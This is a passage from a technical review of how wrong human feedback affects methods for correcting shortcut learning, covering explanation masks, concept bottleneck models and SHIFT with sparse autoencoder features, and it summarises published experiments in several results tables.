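| Missed confounder | High | Low |

On ordinary data, a correct flag can look just like a false one, because acting on either can lower accuracy. In an earlier version of the cat-and-dog experiment, with four planted shortcuts, standard training was right on 99.2% of ordinary test pictures and on none in the worst group. The animals were hard to recognise, and a network that used only the animals could reach only about 73%. A perfect correction would therefore have lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by about 26 points. A developer who kept only corrections that preserve ordinary accuracy would have rejected it and left the model using the shortcuts.

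A false flag can also go unnoticed. If another input replaces the forbidden feature, accuracy barely changes until the two stop being correlated. If the feature matters only for a small group, the loss has little effect on average accuracy. For example, a 30-point drop for 2% of patients lowers overall accuracy by 0.6 points.

Ordinary data can sometimes reveal a missed confounder, because most confounders have exceptions. The model that used earrings was right on only a third of the people in the ordinary test set who wore earrings without lipstick. But a developer has to think of earrings before looking at that group separately. In ImageNet, none of the test pictures of cartons had the watermark, and the standard network was right on only 48% of them, compared with 76% of all pictures. That low score was a clue, but a low score for one class has many possible causes and would not by itself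 lead anyone to a watermark.

Testing under changed conditions has a similar limitation, since someone has to choose which conditions to change. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids the shortcuts researchers already know about, not that it uses meaningful features.

Confounders can also hide one another. Alavi changed one of the eight planted shortcuts at a time and counted how often the network changed its answer. In three of five runs, this test detected none of the shortcuts, because the other seven outweighed the changed one. Measuring how far the network's score moved, even when its answer stayed the same, revealed all eight.

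## How revision methods respond to wrong masks

The harm from a wrong mask depends on the revision method as well as the feature. According to Teso and colleagues, corrections from people are bound to contain errors, and because a mask carries more information than a label, its errors can do damage in more ways. They called for revision methods that tolerate such errors. A few researchers have since tested existing methods with deliberately wrong masks, mostly on images with planted shortcuts.

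### Penalties, rewards and counterexamples

Friedrich and colleagues distinguish three strategies. A penalty method adds a term to the training loss that grows when the model uses the masked region, as the "right for the right reasons" loss does. A reward method uses a mask of the region that the model should use, and its loss falls as the model's explanation gets closer to the mask. A counterexample method changes the data instead of the loss. It copies a training image, alters the masked region and keeps the label, so that the region no longer predicts the label in the copies.

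The best-known reward method, HINT, comes from *Taking a HINT* (2019), which trained models to answer questions about pictures, using maps of which parts of a picture people attend to as masks. Friedrich and colleagues used a version of HINT that penalizes the squared difference between the model's heatmap and the mask at every pixel. Since the mask is zero outside the marked region, this version also pushes the heatmap toward zero there. If an overseer leaves a relevant area out of the mask, the method treats that area like a confounder.

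Counterexamples go back to *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018). The user can mark only what the model's explanation shows, so a confounder that the explanation leaves out will go unmarked. The system replaces the marked part with random values, a fixed alternative or values from other examples of the same class. Using values from the same class would work poorly for the grey squares that Ross and colleagues planted in digit images, because other images of the same digit have squares of the same shade.

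In the toy model from the first section, counterexamples and penalties have the same effect. Suppose each training example gets k copies in which the doubtful feature z is random. Apart from terms that do not involve z's weight w, the originals add (0.5 − w)² to the squared error and the copies add kw². The model learns w = 0.5/(1 + k), the same as with a penalty of strength λ = k. One copy per example therefore halves the weight. If z is relevant, the false flag adds 0.0625 to the squared error, compared with 0.25 under a hard ban. If z is a confounder, the remaining weight leaves an error of 0.0625. A real network may do better when the flag is correct, because it can drop z completely if another feature is enough to classify both the originals and the copies.

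### Half, arbitrary and empty masks

Friedrich and colleagues tested six methods on the digit images with planted squares. An uncorrected network was right on 78.9% of the test images. A network trained on images without squares scored 98.8%, so a perfect correction could add about 20 points. Each method received four kinds of mask:

- A correct mask covered the whole square or, for HINT, the digit.
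- A half mask covered half of that area.
- An arbitrary mask covered a rectangle of 5 × 3 pixels in the middle of the top or bottom edge, where there was neither a square nor a digit.
- An empty mask marked nothing.

Four of the methods use penalties. RRR is the original "right for the right reasons" method, and RRR-G replaces its input gradients with Grad-CAM, a coarse heatmap calculated from the network's last convolutional layer. RBR also accounts for how changing each pixel of a training image would alter the trained model. CDEP separates the part of the network's output due to the masked region from the rest, and penalises that part. The table shows the change in test accuracy relative to the uncorrected network, in percentage points, with the standard deviation over five runs.

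| Method | Strategy | Correct mask | Half mask | Arbitrary mask | Empty mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | Penalty | +19.9 ± 1.2 | +19.6 ± 1.4 | +3.3 ± 6.4 | +1.0 ± 2.8 |
| RRR-G | Penalty | +18.5 ± 1.8 | +9.5 ± 7.0 | −4.2 ± 6.1 | +1.8 ± 3.0 |
| RBR | Penalty | +20.2 ± 1.2 | +17.2 ± 1.8 | −22.1 ± 39.6 | +1.5 ± 1.9 |
| CDEP | Penalty | +18.2 ± 1.8 | +17.9 ± 1.4 | +17.8 ± 1.7 | +3.5 ± 4.5 |
| HINT | Reward | +17.7 ± 1.5 | +17.7 ± 1.6 | +4.1 ± 9.0 | −0.4 ± 6.3 |
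| CE | Counterexamples | +20.0 ± 1.3 | +6.7 ± 3.2 | +0.3 ± 3.0 | +0.2 ± 1.3 |

Friedrich and colleagues call half masks "nearly on par" with correct ones for all the methods. This is true of four methods in the table, but RRR-G kept only about half of its gain and counterexamples a third. Half masks did worse on pictures of clothing with the same squares, where the gain from counterexamples fell from 29.4 points to 3.4, the gain from RBR fell from 29.3 to 16, and even RRR lost about seven of its 31 points.

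Counterexamples work less well because the half of the square left in the copies has the same shade as the whole square. The original images still contain the full square, so the shade still predicts the label in all the training data.

Half masks also leave half the square available, so it is harder to explain why they worked so well for most of the penalties. One possible reason is that a convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the image. A filter that responds to the lower half of a square will also respond to the upper half, so a penalty on the upper half weakens the filter everywhere.

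On the clothing images, HINT gained nothing (−0.1 points) from correct masks, which marked all of each garment, but 21 points from masks that marked only half. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewards were not enough to overcome the squares in these images, but that would not explain why the half masks worked better.

With arbitrary masks, the ideal result is no change, because the masked pixels have nothing to do with the answer. On the digits, every method except CDEP stayed within one standard deviation of no change, but RBR did so only because its results varied widely. Its average fell by 22.1 points, with a standard deviation of 39.6. Two of the five runs collapsing to guessing, with the other three normal, would produce a similar average and spread. Friedrich and colleagues also suspect a collapse, and report that RBR, CDEP and HINT were prone to collapsing unless λ was set carefully.

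Each method's λ was chosen from values between 0.01 and 1,000,000 by accuracy on the test images. The figures for correct masks are therefore somewhat inflated, and a developer could not repeat the procedure without a test set free of the confounder.

This experiment did not test false flags. The arbitrary masks avoided the digit, so no overseer forbade a relevant feature. If a mask covered the digit and the network came to rely entirely on the square, accuracy would drop to about 10%, because the shades are random in the test data. The possible loss from a false flag was therefore about 69 points, compared with a possible gain of 20 from a correct one. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the methods are generally robust to feedback of varying quality, but their results support this only for masks that are incomplete or irrelevant.

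### Improvements that do not depend on the mask

CDEP improved accuracy by 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 points with correct ones, which covered the square. With empty masks, the gain was smaller than its standard deviation. The method therefore seems to need a non-empty mask, but not a correct one. Its penalty may restrict the network in a general way that happens to weaken the shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues consider this worrying for users and question the rationale of a method that corrects the model regardless of the content of the feedback.

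The same problem had already appeared with rewards. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) retested HINT and a related method, SCR, on two test sets. SCR penalises a model if an unimportant region of the picture affects the right answer more than an important one. Models that answer questions about pictures often ignore the picture and give the most common answer for that type of question. The test set VQA-CPv2 exposes this because its common answers differ from those in training, while those in the other set, VQAv2, are the same as in training.

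The researchers guided the models with people's judgements of which regions mattered, with the same judgements inverted, and with random numbers. The inverted judgements directed the models to regions people had considered unimportant. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Guidance | HINT, common answers differ | HINT, common answers the same | SCR, common answers differ | SCR, common answers the same |
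|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 64.4 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| From people | 48.2 | 61.3 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 60.3 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| Random | 48.1 | 59.5 | 49.1 | 61.4 |

On the test with different common answers, all three kinds of guidance raised accuracy by eight or nine points, with no statistically significant differences between them. Models trained with different guidance also got mostly the same questions right and wrong, with an overlap of about 90%. On the other test, all the guidance lowered accuracy, and inverted guidance lowered it by one or two points more than human guidance.

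Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra loss term simply makes the model worse at fitting its training data, so it partly forgets the common answers. With HINT, training accuracy on VQA-CPv2 fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. To test this explanation, they replaced the mask-based loss with one that trained the model to give every possible answer a score of zero on 1% of the examples. Test accuracy rose to 48.9%, as high as with HINT.

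*Taking a HINT* reports an improvement of 5% from attention maps for just 1.5% of the data. If random maps work as well, a small number may be enough because their content is unimportant, rather than because the method uses human judgement efficiently. HINT's performance held up under the worst possible masks in this experiment only because the right ones were not helping either.

### A robust penalty and four kinds of bad mask

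The ordinary gradient penalty can miss a network's dependence on a masked feature, even when the mask is right. Suppose a network's output jumps from 0 to 1 when the shade of the square passes 0.5 and is flat everywhere else. At shades of 0.3 and 0.7 the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero too, although the output depends entirely on the shade.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each training example. Their method, R4, adds this term to the prediction loss:

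λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε

Here x is the input, f is the network's output, and m is the mask, which is 1 where a feature is irrelevant. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so both the change and the gradient count only inside the mask. In the example above, with an ε of 0.3, the neighbourhoods of both shades would include the jump. If the gradient over the masked pixels stays below δ throughout the neighbourhood, changing those pixels by up to ε can move the output by at most δε.

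Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 searches for a bad change step by step, as attackers do when looking for inputs that fool a network. Both can miss the true maximum. Cert-R4 follows the whole range of possible pixel values through the network and calculates an upper bound on the true maximum. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

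| Images | No correction | RRR | Rand-R4 | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with planted squares | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Skin images with planted patches | 48.4 | 68.3 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Skin lesions with real coloured patches | 51.7 | 63.0 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| Plant leaves | 52.5 | 64.8 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

Cert-R4 did best on three of the four, though its accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers. Some of the other scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations on the plant leaves of 21 points for RRR and 29 for Rand-R4.

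The researchers then corrupted the masks for the digits and for the skin images that had planted patches. They enlarged the masks, shrank them, shifted them slightly so that they still overlapped the patch, or moved them far away. Enlarging the masks lowered accuracy the most, and shrinking them had little effect. Shifting them or moving them far away also lowered accuracy, especially on the skin images, where the patches are larger.

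An enlarged mask covers the whole confounder and relevant pixels around it, so it adds a false flag to a correct one. A shrunken mask misses part of the confounder. In this test, therefore, false flags did more damage than partly missed confounders. No other test in either set of mask tests comes closer to measuring the effect of false flags on a penalty method.

The small effect of shrinking agrees with the results for half masks, but shared filters cannot be the whole reason, because the digit network of Ghitu and colleagues has none. Another possible reason is that a smaller exposed area needs larger weights to have the same influence. If n identical pixels together contribute an amount r, each needs a weight of r/n, so the squared weights sum to r²/n. Masking half the pixels doubles that sum. Because training tends to favour small weights, it favours the digit over the shortcut, although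 the network can still use the shortcut.

Ghitu and colleagues advise practitioners to care more about the quality of masks than about their number. On the digits, Cert-R4 scored about the same whether many or few of the images had masks, and its accuracy collapsed only when none had. The advice is less well supported for the older methods. Their accuracy on the digits did not change when the researchers reduced only the share of images with masks, but it depended heavily on weight decay, the general penalty on large parameters. Weight decay may therefore account for much of the benefit that earlier papers credited to masks, just as the benefit of HINT came from a general loss of fit.

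In their main comparison, the researchers lowered weight decay in proportion to the share of images with masks. RRR's accuracy fell steeply as masks became scarcer, but the lower weight decay may have been part of the cause. Masks mattered more on the skin images, where most methods became slightly less accurate when fewer images had masks.

### Boxes that are too large

Doctors seldom have time to trace the outline of an abnormality, so they draw a box around it that also includes healthy tissue. The effect of the extra area depends on whether the loss requires the explanation to cover the whole box.

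Suppose a finding covers 20 cells of a heatmap, the radiologist's box covers those cells and 80 others, and the model's explanation is 1 on the finding and 0 elsewhere. A loss that adds up the differences between the explanation and the box is 80, and rises to 130 if the box grows to 150 cells. The model could reduce this loss only by spreading its explanation over healthy tissue. A loss that measures the share of the explanation outside the box is zero for both box sizes.

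Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared these two kinds of loss on everyday photographs. They enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%. This had almost no effect on the explanations of models trained to increase the share of the explanation inside the box, but when models were trained to fill the box, their explanations matched the true boxes less well as the training boxes grew.

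In another experiment, models learned to tell water birds from land birds using pictures in which every water bird was on water, with boxes for only 1% of the images. Accuracy on water birds on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the share loss and to 51.1% with the box-filling loss. This shows that the share loss can reduce the use of a confounder, but because the boxes were accurate, the experiment doesn't show whether it does so when boxes are too large.

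The result for enlarged boxes need not contradict that of Ghitu and colleagues, who found enlarging to be the worst kind of error, because the two sets of masks have opposite meanings. Ghitu and colleagues mark the forbidden area, so a larger mask forbids more, whereas Rao and colleagues mark the allowed area, so a larger box forbids less and the danger is that it lets in a confounder.

Two recent studies apply the share loss to chest X-rays. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) took the most highlighted half of each Grad-CAM heatmap and penalised the fraction of that half outside the radiologists' boxes. They trained models for seven conditions, using seven versions of the loss at four strengths. As the penalty grew stronger, more of the heatmap's total weight fell inside the boxes, but the heatmaps reached fewer of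 the boxes. Median accuracy was stable, but mean accuracy dropped and the results varied more, so some models must have become less accurate.

*Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) extended the method to images with several abnormalities. The loss compares each abnormality's heatmap only with the boxes for that abnormality. Otherwise, the loss could reward the model for diagnosing an enlarged heart from the area boxed for fluid in the lung. The table compares four networks with no penalty and with the strongest penalty. F1 scores pool all the diagnoses.

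| Network | Share of heatmap inside the boxes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 |

Most of the change in the heatmaps came at a tenth of the maximum strength. The changes in F1 are small and come from a single run per setting, so they could be due to chance. The method helped least where a box was much smaller than one heatmap cell.

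Neither study used deliberately wrong boxes, and both trained and tested on images from one collection, where a confounder would still be predictive. The studies show that heatmaps can move into coarse boxes with little loss of accuracy, but not that the models stopped using confounders. Faruqui and Dubey also merged the boxes when several radiologists had marked the same abnormality, so the model could use any area at least one of them had included. Merging makes false flags rarer but missed confounders more likely.

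When a box is too small, the share loss penalizes the model for using the part of the finding outside it. If the box covers only half of a finding and the model uses the whole finding evenly, half of the explanation lies outside the box and the penalty is 0.5. The model can avoid this penalty by ignoring the half outside the box.

### What each strategy offers under each mistake

When the mask is right, changing the training data can work better than constraining the explanation. In Dembinsky and colleagues' clothing experiments, extra training on pictures showing only the garment raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, compared with at most 1.6 for methods that constrain the explanation. The extra training worked best for shortcuts outside the garment, such as a coloured square in the corner. It helped less when the shortcut was a tint over the whole picture, because the garment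 was tinted too. The researchers leave training with deliberately uninformative masks to future work.

The same directness makes it dangerous to flag a feature wrongly in a counterexample method. If an overseer masks the digit, the copies contain random pixels where the digit was, an intact grey square and the correct label, so the network learns from them to predict the label from the square. The original images still show the digit, which limits the damage, but it can still be large when a confounder is unmarked, as with Alavi's bad edits to bird pictures.

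| Strategy | The mask rules out a relevant feature | The mask misses a confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a forbidden area | The model loses the feature, more completely as λ grows. | Half a mask was often enough for a planted square. The penalty does not touch a separate confounder. |
| Reward for filling the right area | If the loss compares every pixel, it suppresses relevant areas outside the mask. | The loss rewards the model for using a confounder inside the mask. |
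| Penalty on the share outside an allowed area | The model loses evidence outside the box. A box that is too large does not cause this. | The model may use any confounder inside the box. |
| Counterexamples | The copies teach the model to use whatever else predicts the label. | The copies keep the part that the mask missed, and half a mask achieved little. |

A penalty can also help an overseer notice a missed confounder. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised the coloured patches in photographs of skin lesions, the heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of some images, which nobody had marked. With HINT, the heatmaps highlighted the lesion more reliably. That looks better, but an overseer using HINT alone might not have noticed the corners. Neither method improved accuracy on the test images.

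If an overseer is unsure where a confounder ends, these experiments suggest it is better to make the forbidden area slightly too small for a penalty method, or the allowed area slightly too large for a share loss. Both choices protect relevant features but risk letting the model use part of the confounder. That risk is acceptable for a compact confounder, like the metal token on the X-rays, but not for the traces of a hospital's equipment that Zech and colleagues found across most of the image.

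## Wrong labels on concepts inside a model

A mask marks places in an image, but overseers usually think in terms of named properties, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the gender of the person in a biography. Some methods let overseers use these names to correct a model. This allows a new kind of error, because a name may not match what it labels inside the model.

A concept bottleneck model is a network in two parts. The first part estimates the probability that each concept on a fixed list is present in the input. The second part, often just a weighted sum, predicts the answer from those probabilities alone. If the model misidentifies a gull because it failed to detect the orange beak, a person can set "orange beak" to 1, and the second part recalculates the answer without retraining. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) found that such corrections substantially improved accuracy in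 most of the models it tested.

Training these models requires a label for every concept in every example. The most common benchmark, CUB, has 5,994 training photographs of 200 bird species. With the usual 112 concepts, that is about 670,000 labels, and some of them will be wrong.

### What flipped labels do

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability, then trained the model's two parts separately on the altered data. The last column of the table shows accuracy when they replaced every predicted concept with the true one.

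| Labels flipped | Concepts right | Species right | Species right, all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Species accuracy fell by 70 points, even though concept accuracy fell by only 11. One reason is that many concepts are rare, and flipping labels does the most damage to the "present" labels of rare concepts. Suppose a concept is present in 10 of 100 photographs and 20% of the labels flip. The flips leave 8 correct "present" labels and add 18 false ones, so 69% of the "present" labels are wrong, compared with 3% of the "absent" labels.

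The damage was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, which Park and colleagues call susceptible because their accuracy fell by more than the average. With 40% of labels flipped, the models were right about susceptible concepts 39.6% of the time and about the others 98.6% of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the answer were all susceptible. The researchers suspect that these concepts are more ambiguous. The pattern would also fit a model that answers "absent" when unsure. Such a model would be right about the many concepts a bird lacks but wrong about the few that identify it, so its accuracy on those few could fall below the 50% expected from guessing.

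The last column shows that the flips damaged the second part of the model too. With 40% of concept labels flipped, a model given perfect concepts was still less accurate than a model trained on correct labels and given no corrections. Flipping the species labels instead did little harm.

When an overseer can correct only a few concepts, the choice of concepts matters. With 20% of concept labels flipped, correcting ten random concepts per photograph raised accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%, while correcting the ten with the least certain predictions raised it to 82.0%. With 40% flipped, accuracy was only 10.7% even after the ten least certain concepts were corrected.

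The second remedy in the study, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for parameters at which the training loss stays low even after the worst small change to them. On the birds, it added 4.7 points when all the labels were correct, 3.9 when 20% were flipped and 1.0 when 40% were, so most of the benefit there had nothing to do with wrong labels. On a set of animal photographs, the gain grew from 1.3 points to 4.7 as more labels were flipped.

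### Right answers from wrongly named concepts

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) describes three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the second part learns from the concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the first part's predictions. In joint training, both parts learn together, and the first part also adjusts its concept scores to improve the final answer. The scores can then carry information unrelated to the concepts' names, which is called leakage.

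Park and colleagues used independent training for the results above. With 40% of labels flipped, sequential training was hardly more accurate, getting 6.1% of the species right, while joint training still got 50.1%. But the joint model's concept accuracy was only 57.3%, compared with 85.4% for the other two. It kept much of its species accuracy by using the concept scores to carry other information. If an overseer corrects "grey back" in such a model, the number they change may no longer represent a grey back.

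*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a loss that tolerates wrong labels better. The loss is adapted from direct preference optimization, which trains language models on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. For each training image, the model draws concept labels at random from its current probabilities. The loss treats the recorded label as better than the drawn one, without assuming that it is correct. If the two agree, the model does not change.

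Let p be the probability the model gives to the recorded label. The standard loss pushes the model towards that label with a strength of 1 − p. Under the new loss, the model draws a different label with probability 1 − p, so the average strength is (1 − p)². The table compares the two losses in joint training on the birds, with labels flipped within groups of related concepts, for example from red wings to brown wings.

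| Groups altered | Standard loss: species right | Standard loss: concept AUC | Preference loss: species right | Preference loss: concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.3% | 0.937 | 80.0% | 0.952 |
| 10% | 74.1% | 0.914 | 79.6% | 0.941 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 0.851 | 79.3% | 0.893 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 0.757 | 78.4% | 0.804 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 0.652 | 78.0% | 0.695 |

At 40%, species accuracy with the preference loss had fallen by only two points, but concept AUC had fallen almost as far as with the standard loss. The method protects the answers much better than the meaning of the concepts. On the animal photographs, the two losses gave nearly the same accuracy at 40% (87.7% and 87.8%).

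The preference loss also did better when the share of flipped labels rose with the annotators' uncertainty, from 10% of the labels they were surest about to 40% of those they were least sure about. Species accuracy was 79.3% with the preference loss and 73.3% with the standard loss.

Why the method works is less clear. Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort the gradient of their preference loss less than that of the standard loss. But the preference loss has smaller gradients everywhere, and halving the standard loss would satisfy the same inequality. The preference loss also does not detect wrong labels. Suppose a concept is plainly present and 40% of its labels are flipped. Under the standard loss, the gradients from right and wrong labels cancel where 0.6(1 − p) = 0.4p, with p now the probability of "present", which gives p = 0.6. Under the preference loss, they cancel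 where 0.6(1 − p)² = 0.4p², which gives p = 0.55. Both models favour "present", but the one trained with the preference loss is less confident. The preference loss may still help because (1 − p)² shrinks quickly as the model starts to fit a label, which would slow the memorising of individual wrong labels.

A model can also predict fairly well after training on a language model's concept labels, even when many of those labels are wrong. Park and colleagues had ChatGPT label the concepts for each bird species. By their measure, only 21.8% of its annotations agreed with the human ones, yet a model trained on them got 68.5% of the species right, far more than a model trained with 10% of the labels flipped at random. ChatGPT labelled whole species, so its mistakes were probably the same for every photograph of a species. Consistent mistakes can still help a model identify a bird, even though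 the concept names are wrong.

### When the correction itself is wrong

Most studies of these models assume that the person who corrects a concept is right. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, dropped that assumption in a benchmark with pictures of fictional robots, whose body parts determine which of two types they belong to. The system queried the overseer first about the concepts most likely to change its answer. They compared an overseer who was always right, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on each concept, and a language model that was right about 80% of the time overall. The table shows accuracy for a standard concept bottleneck model whose list contained every relevant concept. Without corrections, it scored 84.5%.

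| Overseer | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The simulated expert helped most when it corrected only one concept. A correction replaces the model's accuracy on a concept with the overseer's, so an overseer who is right 80% of the time helps where the model is guessing and hurts where the model is right 95% of the time. The first questions were often about whether the robot had knees, which the model could only guess. Later questions were probably about concepts the model judged better than the expert did.

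The language model's errors were concentrated on the knees, where it was guessing too. On average across two lists of concepts, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved only 11%. When the researchers swapped only the two overseers' answers about knees, the gains swapped as well.

Newer designs did not solve the problem. Two of the three that Skirzyński and colleagues tested lost between 2.5 and 3.5 points on average when the 80% expert corrected them. Park and colleagues also entered wrong values on purpose. Models trained on correct labels lost little accuracy from a few of these, but models trained on flipped labels lost much more from even slight errors.

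People who are unsure of a label could enter a probability instead of a yes or no. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) found that models trained only on definite labels performed badly when given simulated answers of this kind. Training on moderately uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty made performance worse.

Correcting a model's concepts can make an answer worse even when the correction is right. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), strengthening the concepts that were present raised accuracy on ImageNet from 81.7% to 87.1%, but it also made 2.7% of the previously right answers wrong. The harm is much greater when a model relies on leakage, which is extra information carried in its exact concept scores. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a model on robot concepts labelled by another AI model, and it scored 71.9%.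 Replacing one concept's score with its true value lowered accuracy to 60.8%, and replacing all of them lowered it to 53.6%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers rounded the model's own concept scores to yes or no, so the model had been using information in the exact scores.

The robot benchmark also includes a wrongly flagged concept. Knees should count against one of the types, but the researchers forbade a negative weight on them, which set the weight to zero. A developer might do the same, since both types can have knees and the model cannot detect them. The ban lowered training accuracy only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and it raised accuracy on new robots when nobody corrected the concepts. But with the ban, correcting every concept added only one or two points, compared with about eight without it. A developer who tested the model without an overseer would have concluded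 that the ban improved it.

Overseers cannot supply a missing concept by correcting the ones on the list. In another version, the list named only the six foot shapes seen in training, and 40% of the test robots had other shapes. Even after an overseer corrected every concept on the list, the model was correct on 77% of those robots and 92% of the rest.

### Sparse autoencoder features and SHIFT

Language models do not come with a list of named concepts. At each word, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and a single number usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this state, x, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

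x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Each direction vᵢ is a feature, and fᵢ measures how active it is. Most features have fᵢ = 0 at any given word. The constant b is the same for every word, and ε is the part the dictionary doesn't capture. To work out what a learned feature represents, people look at texts in which it is active and write a description, such as "female pronouns". In a concept bottleneck model, people instead choose the name first and then train the model to make the concept fit it.

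Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to correct a classifier built on a small language model, Pythia-70M. Their procedure, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy.
2. Have a person inspect each one and mark those irrelevant to the task.
3. Set the activity of the marked features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier without them.

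The classifier had to tell nurses from professors by their biographies. In its training data, all the nurses were women and all the professors were men, so the labels didn't show whether it was supposed to learn profession or gender. On balanced test data, it identified the profession in 61.9% of cases, and its answers matched the person's gender in 87.4%. After a person marked 55 features for removal, the gender match fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

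*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* later showed that much simpler corrections do almost as well or better on these biographies. The table combines its results with those of Marks and colleagues. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

| Correction | Profession right | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
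| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Only the 10 word-level features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Deleting gendered words and training on the rest | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Training on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Ten features that respond to individual words accounted for most of the improvement, and deleting words such as "she" and "Mr" required no autoencoder. The critics conclude only that the biographies are too easy a test, not that SHIFT is a bad method. The biographies are also an easy test of the overseer, because anyone can see that a feature for "she" is irrelevant to a person's profession.

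Still, the person's choices compared well with a program's. Marks and colleagues had the program pick features using balanced data, which the person did not need. Overall accuracy was the same with either set of choices, but worst-group accuracy was 62.9% with the program's, 13 points lower than with the person's.

### Successors that replace the person

Later studies have mostly automated the marking. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised in one subject, which raised worst-group accuracy to 88.5% before retraining. A program picked the features using balanced data, so the result is not evidence about human marks. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), a program selected 50 candidate features, and a language model did part of the overseer's job by filtering them for interpretability. The autoencoders' scores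 before and after this filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the filter moderately changed the ranking.

The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) dropped the language-model judge to avoid its cost and possible biases. It trains a simple classifier to detect the confounder and removes the features that contribute most to it. Human and automated checks found that these features fitted the intended concepts well. The score measures how much of the possible improvement the removal achieves:

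S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is accuracy before removal, A_abl is accuracy after it, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the confounder's influence. With the figures from Marks and colleagues, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Aligned Training* (2026) use the same score to compare ways of building autoencoders. *Aligned Training* reports consistent gains over standard training on a Pythia model.

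A_abl does not measure how many features the overseer marked wrongly. Missing a gender feature and removing a profession feature both lower it, so a score of 0.86 could reflect either mistake or both. To measure the overseer's errors, researchers would have to remove features wrongly on purpose, as others have done with masks.

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) instead removed the unwanted concepts during training. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, suppresses these concepts while the model learns a new task, so that it is less likely to rely on them. The critics of the biographies test include this work among the follow-ups with harder data and promising results, though they still call the settings fairly artificial.

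### Wrong descriptions and mixed features

An overseer who marks internal features relies on their descriptions, and a description can mislead if it is based only on the texts that activate the feature most strongly. For example, a feature might respond most strongly to "she" and more weakly to words about caring for patients. A person who sees only the strongest examples will describe it as "female pronouns" and mark it as irrelevant. That judgement is reasonable given the description, but it is partly wrong because the feature also responds to words about patient care.

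Such errors add up over many features. Suppose 90% of descriptions are right and an overseer correctly judges 90% of the features whose descriptions are right. Then only 81% of the marks have a sound basis, and about ten marks in a set of 55 features would not. Any of those ten that turn out right do so by luck. Having more overseers vote would reduce the errors of judgement but not those in the descriptions, because they would all read the same wrong text.

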